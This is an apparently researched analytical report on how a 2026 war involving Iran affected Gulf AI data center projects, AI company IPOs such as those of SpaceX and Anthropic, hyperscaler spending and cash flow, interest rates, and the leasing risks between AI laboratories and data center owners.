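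Spreading chips across many sites suits inference better than training, which works best with all the chips close together. The UAE could still train large models at a single site of several hundred megawatts, but that site would be an especially valuable target.

**Undersea cables** are harder to protect than buildings. A Gulf data center that serves India or East Africa needs them to reach its customers, and some run through the Strait of Hormuz. If Iran cut a cable there, mines and missiles might prevent ships from repairing it safely. Liang and Christian both treated the cables as a risk, but neither estimated the cost.

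Operators could send the data another way, such as overland to Fujairah or Oman, outside the strait. A detour adds about 1 millisecond to a round trip for every 100 kilometers, so 5,000 extra kilometers would add only 50 milliseconds. A bigger concern than the delay is that the remaining cables might not be able to carry all the traffic. An undamaged Gulf data center could then still have trouble selling its computing abroad.

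Customers will also pay more. Christian expected many to start keeping backups in a second region, often with another cloud company. Storing only a copy of its data abroad might add a little to a bank's bill, while keeping a complete second system running could nearly double it. These costs make the Gulf less attractive even to customers whose data center is never hit.

### What companies are still building

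Khazna had planned to have the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi running in the fourth quarter. By 8 December it had finished both buildings and was starting to test the power, cooling and other systems, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It was also preparing to build the next phase. The campus could still open on time, but only about three weeks of the quarter remained.

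The table shows how far the main projects had got at the date of the latest report on each.

| Project | Planned size | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus, first two buildings | 200 megawatts | Construction finished, testing beginning (December) |
| Khazna data center in Ajman, UAE | 100 megawatts | Close to delivery (December) |
| Project Falcon in Al-Ain, UAE | 200 megawatts | Framework agreement signed (December) |
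| Khazaen campus in Oman | 45 megawatts | Planned (November) |
| Humain's data centers in Saudi Arabia | More than 6 gigawatts | Company seeking an initial $2.5 billion (September) |
| Amazon's share of a Saudi AI zone | Up to 50 megawatts | Due by 2028 (September) |

The smaller projects suggest that developers still see demand in the region. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the progress in Ajman. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) described the new plans in Al-Ain, and Prabhu (2026), in *45MW AI data centre campus planned at Khazaen*, described those in Oman. But a framework agreement is an early step, and the Al-Ain and Oman projects may never reach their planned size.

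Saudi Arabia has larger plans but has made less progress on them so far. Humain said in September that its plan for more than 6 gigawatts was on schedule despite the war. The $2.5 billion it was trying to raise would pay for only about 80 megawatts at Stargate UAE's price per megawatt, although it could borrow more. Microsoft said its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November.

Amazon was willing to expand in the Gulf even though Iran had attacked it more than any other company. It promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028, less than 1 percent of what Humain wants to build. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that Gulf funds could supply the buildings and electricity, but that the largest projects might end up without servers unless Western hyperscalers made long-term commitments.

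## Did the war close the stock market to AI companies?

The war stopped most new US stock market listings for about seven weeks, but it did not keep out the biggest AI companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI laboratory xAI, and Anthropic have since held the two largest initial public offerings (IPOs) on record. Several smaller companies that depend on AI spending postponed or withdrew their listings in the autumn, mainly because investors thought the shares were overpriced. OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and has not blamed the war for the wait.

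### How banks price an IPO

A company going public hires investment banks, known as underwriters, to sell its shares. The banks estimate what the shares are worth, largely from the share prices of similar listed companies, and the company publishes a price range. Its managers then spend a week or two on a roadshow, presenting the business to large investors. These investors tell the banks how many shares they want and what they would pay. The company and its banks usually settle the final price the evening before trading starts.

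Underwriters typically set the IPO price below what they expect the shares to trade at, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). The discount rewards investors for buying into a company with no trading history. In a turbulent market, investors want a bigger discount because the whole market could fall just after they buy.

Large swings can also make the price range out of date before the sale. If share prices typically move 1 percent a day, and each day's move is independent of the last, they will typically move about 3 percent over a nine-day roadshow. If they move 3 percent a day, they will typically move about 9 percent over the same period. Anthropic's range in November was $70 to $78, only about 5 percent either side of the midpoint. A company can lower its range, but investors will take that as a sign of weak demand, and some may then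 drop out.

In South Korea, six of the nine companies that took orders from institutional investors in November withdrew their IPOs, 윤 (2026) reported in *11월 IPO 공모 줄철회⋯실적 불확실성·몸값 부담 '발목'* ("IPO withdrawals pile up in November"). Many had shaky profit forecasts or relied on one big customer, but Kosdaq, the Korean exchange for smaller companies, also fell 13 percent during the week when two of them were taking orders. If a company sets its price when its rivals trade at ten times their annual profit, and the rivals then fall to six times, it would have to cut its price by 40 percent to look as good a deal as before. A company with enough cash may prefer to wait.

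### Seven quiet weeks

*Capital Markets Lawyers Wait for Windows of War Calm to Pounce* (Strom, 2026) describes new US listings as "mostly dormant" after the bombing began on 28 February. The slowdown is hard to see in first-quarter totals because two of the three months came before the war. US companies raised more than $23 billion in IPOs, 91 percent more than in the first quarter of 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Mega IPOs set to test U.S. market depth despite volatility*. Worldwide, the number of listings fell 4 percent to 297, but proceeds rose 47 percent to $44 billion because the average listing grew from about $97 million to $148 million.

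There is little evidence that the war kept technology companies off the stock market. BNN Bloomberg linked only one delay to the conflict, a one-day delay by the Japanese payments company PayPay, which then went ahead with its IPO. The business software company Visma postponed a London listing that could have valued it at $20 billion, and the Dutch telecoms company Odido postponed a €1 billion sale, but the article gives no reason for either decision. Visma's decision could have been a response to falling software shares rather than the war.

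No AI company seems to have publicly postponed a listing because of the fighting, but a company that had not announced its plans could wait without anyone noticing. David Peinsipp, a lawyer at Cooley, told Strom that many clients had been "rushing to the starting line and then waiting for the moment."

Soon after the April ceasefire, bankers were preparing to raise more than $15 billion in the following weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wave of $15 Billion US IPOs Runs Headlong Into War’s New Phase* (2026), although peace talks had just failed and the US Navy was beginning its blockade. On 16 and 17 April, five large companies went public in the United States and raised more than $5 billion. One of them, the military drone maker Aevex, sped up its roadshow to sell its shares during the truce.

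Shares in all five companies rose on their first day of trading, by an average of 36.5 percent. A company whose shares rise that much has sold them for about 27 percent less than buyers would pay a day later. The banks probably set low prices to be sure of selling the shares, so these gains are the best sign that the war lowered prices as well as delaying sales. The evidence is still weak, because five companies are a small sample and popular IPOs can jump in peacetime too.

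### SpaceX and a record quarter

In the second quarter of 2026, 48 US IPOs raised a record $104.8 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *2Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026). SpaceX accounted for $75 billion of that, more than all US IPOs in the previous two years combined. The other 47 raised about $30 billion, which alone would have made the quarter the biggest since 2021. Nine of them raised at least $1 billion each, led by Cerebras, which makes AI chips.

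SpaceX's total eventually reached $85.7 billion. The sale was a large test of whether investors would buy new shares during the war, but only partly a test of demand for AI, because SpaceX also builds rockets and runs a satellite network. Its shares began trading on 12 June, five days before Trump and Pezeshkian signed their memorandum, when the Strait of Hormuz was still mostly shut. Oil prices had been falling for a month, so investors may already have been expecting peace.

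The return of war in July had much less effect on share sales than its outbreak had in March. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the next day the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix sold about $26.5 billion of shares in the United States (Estrada, 2026, *Why the 2026 IPO boom is about to broaden beyond AI mega-deals*). The shares opened 14 percent above the sale price, though SK Hynix was easier to value than a newcomer because it already had shares trading in Seoul.

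One plausible explanation is that investors knew more by July. In March nobody knew how high oil would go or whether the world would fall into recession. By July the economy had survived several months of very expensive oil. Investors can price shares much more easily in a bad situation they understand than when the outlook changes every day.

### The autumn cancellations

By late July, SpaceX's shares were almost 15 percent below their IPO price and more than 40 percent below their peak of $201.80. The bankers and investors quoted in ION Analytics' *SpaceX’s share price woes dampen IPO outlook for 2H26* worried about high AI valuations, the cost of data centers, and cheap Chinese models, but did not mention the war.

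They also feared that too many shares would soon be for sale. Early shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the IPO when they cannot sell. SpaceX's lock-up was due to end on 6 August for about 20 percent of the company. That stake was worth roughly $300 billion at the time, three and a half times what the IPO had raised.

Investors were still interested in some new shares. One told ION Analytics that demand would grow for "highly defensive stories" such as Jersey Mike's, an American sandwich chain that was then on its roadshow. This suggests that the caution was mainly about AI, because investors worried mainly about the war would probably not have seen a restaurant company as safe when its customers were paying more for fuel.

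Over the next few months, a string of companies with some connection to AI held back:

| Company | Business | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank's energy business | Energy | Postponed (September) |
| Holtec | Nuclear power | Postponed (September) |
| Oura | Smart rings | Postponed on the day it was due to set its price (29 September) |
| Firmus | AI data centers | Withdrew (9 October) |
| AirTrunk | Data centers | Reportedly paused (13 October) |
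| Nscale | AI cloud computing | Considered a delay (November) |

SoftBank's energy business and Holtec postponed their IPOs after investors balked, according to Goswami (2026), in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*. At the same time, SoftBank found plenty of buyers for risky bonds to fund its investment in OpenAI. Goswami concluded that the most direct bets on AI were holding up, while smaller deals further down the supply chain were weak.

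Valuation was also the main problem at Oura and Firmus, according to 虎嗅网's *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026) ("AI companies' IPOs start to hit the brakes"). Oura reportedly had orders for about four times the shares on offer but could not agree with investors on a price. Firmus, an Australian company partly owned by Nvidia, considered cutting its price by a quarter, from 11 to 8.25 Australian dollars, but still could not find enough buyers.

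The doubts about Firmus are understandable, because it wanted a valuation of $30.6 billion (Levi, 2026, *Nvidia-backed AI startup Firmus abruptly cancels $5 billion IPO*) but had only 42 megawatts of data centers in operation. That is about $730 million per operating megawatt, more than fifteen times Foxconn's estimate of the cost of building one. Investors would have been paying almost entirely for data centers that had not been built yet.

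Nscale, a British company also backed by Nvidia, considered delaying a $35 billion listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale considers delaying $35 billion IPO* (2026). Most of the companies in the table build data centers or supply their power, the businesses where Olson expected trouble. But the reports attribute the trouble to high prices and unproven plans, and they mention the war only indirectly, through interest rates.

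The US Federal Reserve raised its rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, and the war had contributed to the inflation that led to such increases. Higher rates most reduce the value of companies whose profits are far in the future. If investors value a company on a profit it will make in ten years, and the return they require rises from 8 to 8.25 percent a year, the company's value falls by about 2 percent. The required return would have to rise by about 3 percentage points to justify the 25 percent price cut that Firmus considered. So the war may have made these listings a little harder to sell, but it cannot explain why they failed.

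### Anthropic lists in a falling market

Anthropic confidentially filed draft IPO papers on 1 June and said the sale would "depend on market conditions and other factors" (Anthropic 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) forecast a debut as soon as the fall, and by late July bankers and investors were talking about October. Anthropic listed on 19 November, at most a few weeks late.

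Market conditions were much worse by then. AI shares plunged on 5 November, after Democrats won the midterm elections and investors feared new limits on data centers. On the prediction market Kalshi, traders cut the odds of an Anthropic IPO in 2026 from nearly 90 percent before the elections to less than 60 percent, according to 钛媒体's *史上最大IPO，会被AI恐慌挡住吗？* ("Will AI panic stop the biggest IPO in history?"). Nvidia then ousted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, which unsettled investors further.

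Even so, Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its range, and sold 980 million of them instead of the planned 825 million (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The sale raised $81 billion, a third more than the roughly $61 billion that the planned number of shares would have raised at the middle of the range. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion when it raised money privately in May.

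The underwriters also used their full option to buy another 15 percent of the shares at the same price. According to Anthropic (2026), that took the total to $93.5 billion, with $91.6 billion going to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately at $83. This private sale is weaker evidence of investor demand, because these companies make chips or sell computing, and some of the money will probably come back to them as orders.

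Anthropic's shares have swung wildly since then:

| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| 19 November, close | About $97 | 17% higher |
| 24 November, lowest | $75.61 | 9% lower |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 1% lower |
| 3 December, close | $119.68 | 44% higher |

Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading while major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on worries about AI, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). At that day's closing price, the 980 million shares were worth about $14 billion more than Anthropic and its shareholders had sold them for. On 24 November the shares fell below the $83 IPO price, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026), which made the discount look less generous.

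BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) connected the fall to a broad selloff in technology shares. The S&P 500 had just entered a correction, a drop of at least 10 percent from its recent high. The article also mentioned concerns about high AI valuations and rising interest rates, which could make data centers even more expensive. Anthropic missed a rally in other AI shares on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Huang and Nvidia's shares rose by almost 30 percent.

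The rebound was just as fast. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, wrote on 2 December that sales by insiders and the end of lock-ups could still bring the price down. The next day Anthropic's shares rose another 8.3 percent to a record close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) ("Anthropic shares rise 8.3 percent to a record close"). They closed at $119.68, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). That price values the company at roughly $2.2 trillion.

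Some of this demand was automatic. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its main indexes at the close on 30 November, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy its shares. Anthropic rose 15.86 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The research firm Intropic estimated that such funds could buy up to 30 percent of the shares in the offering by the end of the year.

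The war explains neither the fall nor the rebound well. Between 24 November and 3 December, Anthropic's shares rose 58 percent from their lowest price, while the war continued much as before and Brent crude stayed roughly in the $90s.

### Why OpenAI is waiting

Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that in late June OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO until 2027 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By then Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and OpenAI's losses were growing.

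Altman gave a different reason in September. He ruled out a 2026 IPO for OpenAI and said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public." A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were moving recklessly. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future catastrophe than about present problems.

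Her doubt seems reasonable, because reports of a delay began more than two months before that resignation. The timing also counts against the war as the cause. In late June the ceasefire was holding and oil was close to its prewar price, so if OpenAI had been waiting for the war to calm down, it would have had little reason to put off its listing then.

OpenAI could wait because investors had already put more than $180 billion into it. It may also have wanted to avoid competing with Anthropic for the same buyers. When Anthropic filed in June, analysts doubted there was enough investor demand for two major AI IPOs at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, but he has an interest in saying so because he has shares to sell next year.

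### What part did the war play?

The war clearly delayed listings in March and early April, and it may have forced the first companies to list after that to accept low prices. There is no good evidence that it made any AI company cancel its listing. Fear of an AI bubble did more than the war to stop listings in the autumn. That fear can also explain why investors turned down Firmus but bought Anthropic, whose revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of the same period a year earlier.

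The size of the offerings probably mattered too. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $179 billion from their IPOs in just over five months. Fund managers who wanted those shares needed cash to buy them, and smaller companies with unproven businesses were easy to skip.

Anthropic might have got more than $83 a share in a peaceful year with lower interest rates. But the war may also have given it another reason to go public. Anthropic had promised to spend far more on computing than it had in cash, and selling shares becomes a more attractive way to pay when lenders charge more. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that inflation fears had made borrowing more expensive.

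## Were data center owners hurt and AI laboratories spared?

The laboratories did well during the war, as Olson expected, but so did the hyperscalers' cloud businesses. By October the four biggest spenders had raised their combined spending plans for 2026, and Amazon's cloud revenue was growing at its fastest pace in nearly five years. Most of the four alarmed investors by spending more cash than they took in, but they did so by choice, to build more AI data centers. The war's clearest effect on the owners was indirect, through inflation and higher interest rates.

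### Growth on both sides

| Measure | Before the war | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $650 billion | $720–740 billion (October) |
| Amazon's part of that | $200 billion (February) | $220 billion (October) |
| Amazon's cloud revenue | $33 billion (third quarter of 2025) | $46 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
| Google's cloud revenue | About $15 billion (third quarter of 2025) | $30.7 billion (third quarter of 2026) |
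| Amazon's free cash flow over 12 months | $14.8 billion (to September 2025) | -$42.4 billion (to September 2026) |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue | About $14 billion (February) | About $68 billion (third quarter) |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $21.4 billion (around the end of 2025) | More than $40 billion (May) |

The October total comes from EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Amazon had announced a $200 billion plan in February and raised it in July, the month the ceasefire collapsed, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

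Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and $16.28 billion of that came in the first half. By subtraction, it took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate.

The four hyperscalers' spending plans rose by 11 to 14 percent after February, although Otto had warned in March that expensive energy could force companies to cut them. But the increase does not show that the war did no harm. Without the war, the four might have planned to spend $780 billion. They had also ordered much of this year's equipment and construction before anyone knew how long the war would last, and some of those contracts are hard to leave. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past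 2031. Part of the increase may also only cover the much higher price of memory chips.

Plans for 2027 are better evidence, because the companies described them after eight months of war. Alphabet expected its capital expenditure to rise from $200 billion this year to $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Amazon also expected a significant increase. These plans suggest that neither company thinks the war has made data centers a bad investment.

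No hyperscaler appears to have publicly blamed the war for a cut in its AI spending. On Amazon's October earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said the company could afford its plans, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In June, a banker and an investor quoted in ION Analytics' *SpaceX sucks oxygen from markets as AI capital raising, bubble fears grow* (2026) said the war had hurt company results less than feared. Both saw the huge sums AI companies were raising as a far greater risk to markets.

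A lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a company might not mention a cost that added a percent or two to its bills. Profit margins are more informative. Amazon's cloud business earned $17.8 billion before interest and tax in the third quarter, or 39 percent of its revenue, up from about 35 percent a year earlier. Otto herself noted that Google Cloud's margin also widened, to 36.2 percent. If a cloud company's power bill equals 5 percent of its revenue and rises by half, its margin falls by 2.5 percentage points. Amazon's margin rose by about 4 points despite any such loss.

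These margins may flatter the owners a little, because most of what the hyperscalers spent in 2026 has yet to reduce their profits.

### Why most hyperscalers ran short of cash

Free cash flow is the cash a company gets from its operations minus what it spends on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. Construction spending lowers free cash flow sooner than it lowers profit. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and positive at Microsoft.

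Amazon's free cash flow fell by about $57 billion over the 12 months to September because its capital spending rose more than the cash from its operations. Operations brought in $168.3 billion, about $38 billion more than in the previous 12 months, but net purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, which the company attributed mainly to AI (Amazon, 2026). If the war had been the main problem, through expensive power or weak demand, the cash from operations should have fallen first.

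Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure in the quarter, 121 percent of the cash its operations produced. It could still raise money easily. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reported that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, more than four times the $9.1 billion shortfall. Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year, so the shortfall will probably grow.

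Investors reacted badly, and Alphabet's shares fell 12.64 percent to $283.82 on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). It was the company's largest one-day percentage fall on record. By the next day, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, was down more than 5.8 percent for the month, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen* (2026).

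Alphabet's disappointing search business may explain this better than the damage to data center owners that Olson predicted. Search revenue grew by 12 percent when analysts had expected 15, while cloud revenue had just doubled. One fund manager, David Wagner, told clients that the cloud business had done well and "the problem is everything else." The technology analyst Luke Lango blamed the way Alphabet was paying for AI, not a lack of demand.

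Investors also treated the data center owners differently. Meta worried them with plans to raise a record $97.5 billion, which could reduce existing shareholders' stakes. But Reuters found that Microsoft and SpaceX had shown signs that their AI spending was starting to pay off. SpaceX was spending more cash than its operations produced, so negative free cash flow alone did not decide how investors reacted. They seemed to care more about whether the spending was bringing in revenue. Goldman Sachs had found the same preference before the war, so the war probably did not create it.

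Smaller companies were more financially vulnerable. ION Analytics reported that shares in Super Micro, which makes AI servers, fell 38 percent after the company announced a $7 billion fundraising in June. Microsoft, by contrast, had taken in almost $183 billion from its operations in its latest financial year and was reportedly planning its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years, for about $25 billion.

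### How the war made borrowing more expensive

Olson wrote about energy prices for data centers but barely mentioned interest rates. Expensive oil raises inflation, and central banks tend to respond by raising rates, so the war can make borrowing more expensive for a data center owner in Texas even if gas there stays cheap.

The US Federal Reserve held its rate at 3.50 to 3.75 percent in June, for the fourth meeting in a row, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US Federal Reserve holds rates steady, raises inflation expectations* (2026). On 16 September it raised the range to 3.75 to 4.00 percent, its first increase since 2023. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* linked the decision to the war's effect on energy prices and inflation. The Fed left rates unchanged in October, but its officials had signaled that they might well raise them again by the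 end of the year, according to Irwin's *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (2026).

The total change is probably more than a quarter of a percentage point. Ma reported that investors gave up hope in June of further rate cuts in the near future. If the Fed raised its rate by a quarter point when it would otherwise have cut it by a quarter point, borrowers would be paying half a point more.

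The war was only one cause of high interest rates. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said in October that inflation had been above the 2 percent target for close to six years (Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*). He also described a strong economy in which business investment, led by technology, was probably growing at about a double-digit rate. AI construction adds to demand for workers and materials, so it may also have helped keep rates high.

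Data center owners usually pay more than the US government does to borrow for the same period. Ten-year government bonds yielded about 4.5 percent in early June, so a developer whose lenders wanted another 2 percentage points for the risk would have paid about 6.5 percent. The war mainly affects the government yield, through inflation, while the extra charge depends more on whether lenders trust the developer to fill its buildings.

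That extra charge appears to have grown. Reuters reported that the cost of insuring against defaults by AI companies had surged by the end of October. Ortutay attributed the higher cost of borrowing partly to inflation fears and partly to the industry's enormous need for cash. Lenders worried that AI companies had taken on too much debt without a clear path to profit, though they might have had the same worry without the war.

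An extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $1 billion a year. That is less than half a percent of what Amazon plans to spend in 2026, so it would hardly change the company's plans. Higher rates would matter more to a developer that borrows most of its money. If it built a 1-gigawatt data center for $47 billion, Foxconn's estimate, and borrowed 80 percent of the cost, an extra percentage point would add about $376 million a year in interest. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of such a site's power use, that is equivalent to raising its electricity price by 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or its power bill by almost two thirds.

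Even the quarter-point rise in September would cost this developer about $94 million a year if its lenders passed on all of it. The war had little effect on US gas prices, so higher interest probably cost American developers more than higher power bills did. But the increase applies only to new loans, variable-rate loans, and old debts that the owner has to refinance. A company that sold ten-year bonds at a fixed rate before the war still pays the same interest on them.

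Interest rates may stop rising in spring 2027. Annual inflation compares prices with those of a year earlier, and from March the comparison will be with months when oil was already expensive. Economists expect this to give central banks more room to leave rates unchanged, the Council on Foreign Relations article reported. But food prices could still push inflation up. The war restricted supplies of fertilizer ingredients, which raises the cost of growing food, and food makes up 13.5 percent of the US consumer price index, about twice as much as energy.

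### What computing costs the laboratories

The accounts Anthropic published before its IPO partly support Olson's description of a cheaper software business. Anthropic spent $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 and had free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter.

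Most of Anthropic's computing costs were rent. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and new models. Together these came to $12.1 billion, about three quarters of its revenue. But its finances were improving quickly. In the second quarter, its computing costs were $5.6 billion, about half of its $11.6 billion revenue.

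Serving customers took only about 15 percent of Anthropic's revenue, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 60 percent for 2025. Training and research still took about 80 percent of its computing bill, so inference did not come to dominate the bill as sales grew. This makes Olson's point about postponing new models look stronger, since Anthropic had far more spending to cut in research than in serving customers. But postponing models would save money only on computing that Anthropic had not already promised to pay for.

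By November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic expected to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first 12 months, payments through 2030 would average about $117 billion a year.

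Anthropic can afford the first payments. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO brought in more, and only $6.2 billion of debt. An extra percentage point of interest would cost it at most $62 million a year on its debt, but could earn it about $1.2 billion on its cash. Higher interest rates may therefore have helped the laboratory in the short run while they hurt the owners of heavily indebted data centers.

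In the long run, Anthropic depends on its customers. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that paid by usage, and many could use less or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic would have to pay for computing in the year starting in October. Olson expected business clients to keep their contracts through the war. Most seem to have done so, and many spent more, though their contracts did not require it.

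Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company plans for slow growth, close to the worst tenth of the outcomes it considers likely. That lowers the risk of running out of money but doesn't remove it, because Anthropic has to reserve computing capacity years before it knows what customers will want.

OpenAI has not published a comparable prospectus, so its position is harder to judge. In March, after the war had begun, it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the blog anintent, which cited TechCrunch. Investors were still willing to fund an AI laboratory during the fighting.

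### Who carries the risk in a long lease

Suppose a laboratory has revenue of $100 billion a year, pays a data center owner $70 billion in rent for computing and has $20 billion of other costs, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If its customers then cut their use by 15 percent, its revenue falls to $85 billion. If it cannot cancel any computing, it still pays the owner $70 billion and loses $5 billion.

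If the laboratory can cancel 15 percent of its computing, its rent falls to $59.5 billion and it still makes a profit of $5.5 billion. The data center owner loses $10.5 billion in rent and has to find another customer for the chips. Demand falls by the same amount in both cases, and whether the laboratory or the owner bears the loss depends on the contract.

Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts but not others. Tully reported that about 70 percent of a $630 billion group of its agreements, by value, cannot be canceled. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says that Anthropic's deal for SpaceX's computing, at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice. The payments remaining from December total about $37.5 billion, but the notice period means Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. SpaceX therefore carries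 more of the risk that demand will fall. In exchange, it can take its chips back if another customer offers more or if it needs them for its own models.

A fixed rent also protects a laboratory from its landlord's higher power and interest costs, but only until the next lease. Anthropic is growing fast and has to keep signing new leases, so it loses this protection sooner than a company that rents the same computers year after year.

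Even a contract that nobody can cancel protects a landlord only if the tenant can pay. If Anthropic ran out of money, its landlords would have empty buildings and used chips, and other companies would lose money too. One financing vehicle borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, capefearadvisors reported, and the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. Broadcom could therefore have to repay lenders for chips it doesn't own or use.

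The largest data center owners have a lot to lose if the laboratories fail. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Amazon's cloud customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have committed to buy $578 billion of services in total. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so it could lose both rent and investment gains if Anthropic got into trouble.

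Fixed rents and large cash reserves can protect the AI laboratories from data center owners' costs for a year or two, but not for the length of a 20-year lease. So far, Olson was right that the laboratories would stay strong, but wrong to expect a large gap between them and the biggest owners. The companies that struggled were mostly smaller developers and suppliers that needed outside money and had little revenue.

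Anthropic is also becoming more like an owner. It has begun to buy chips and equip data centers that other companies operate, and it plans to set up data centers of its own, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost. If Anthropic buys them, it will need the cash years before it recovers the money from customers, and it will bear the loss if a better chip makes them obsolete.
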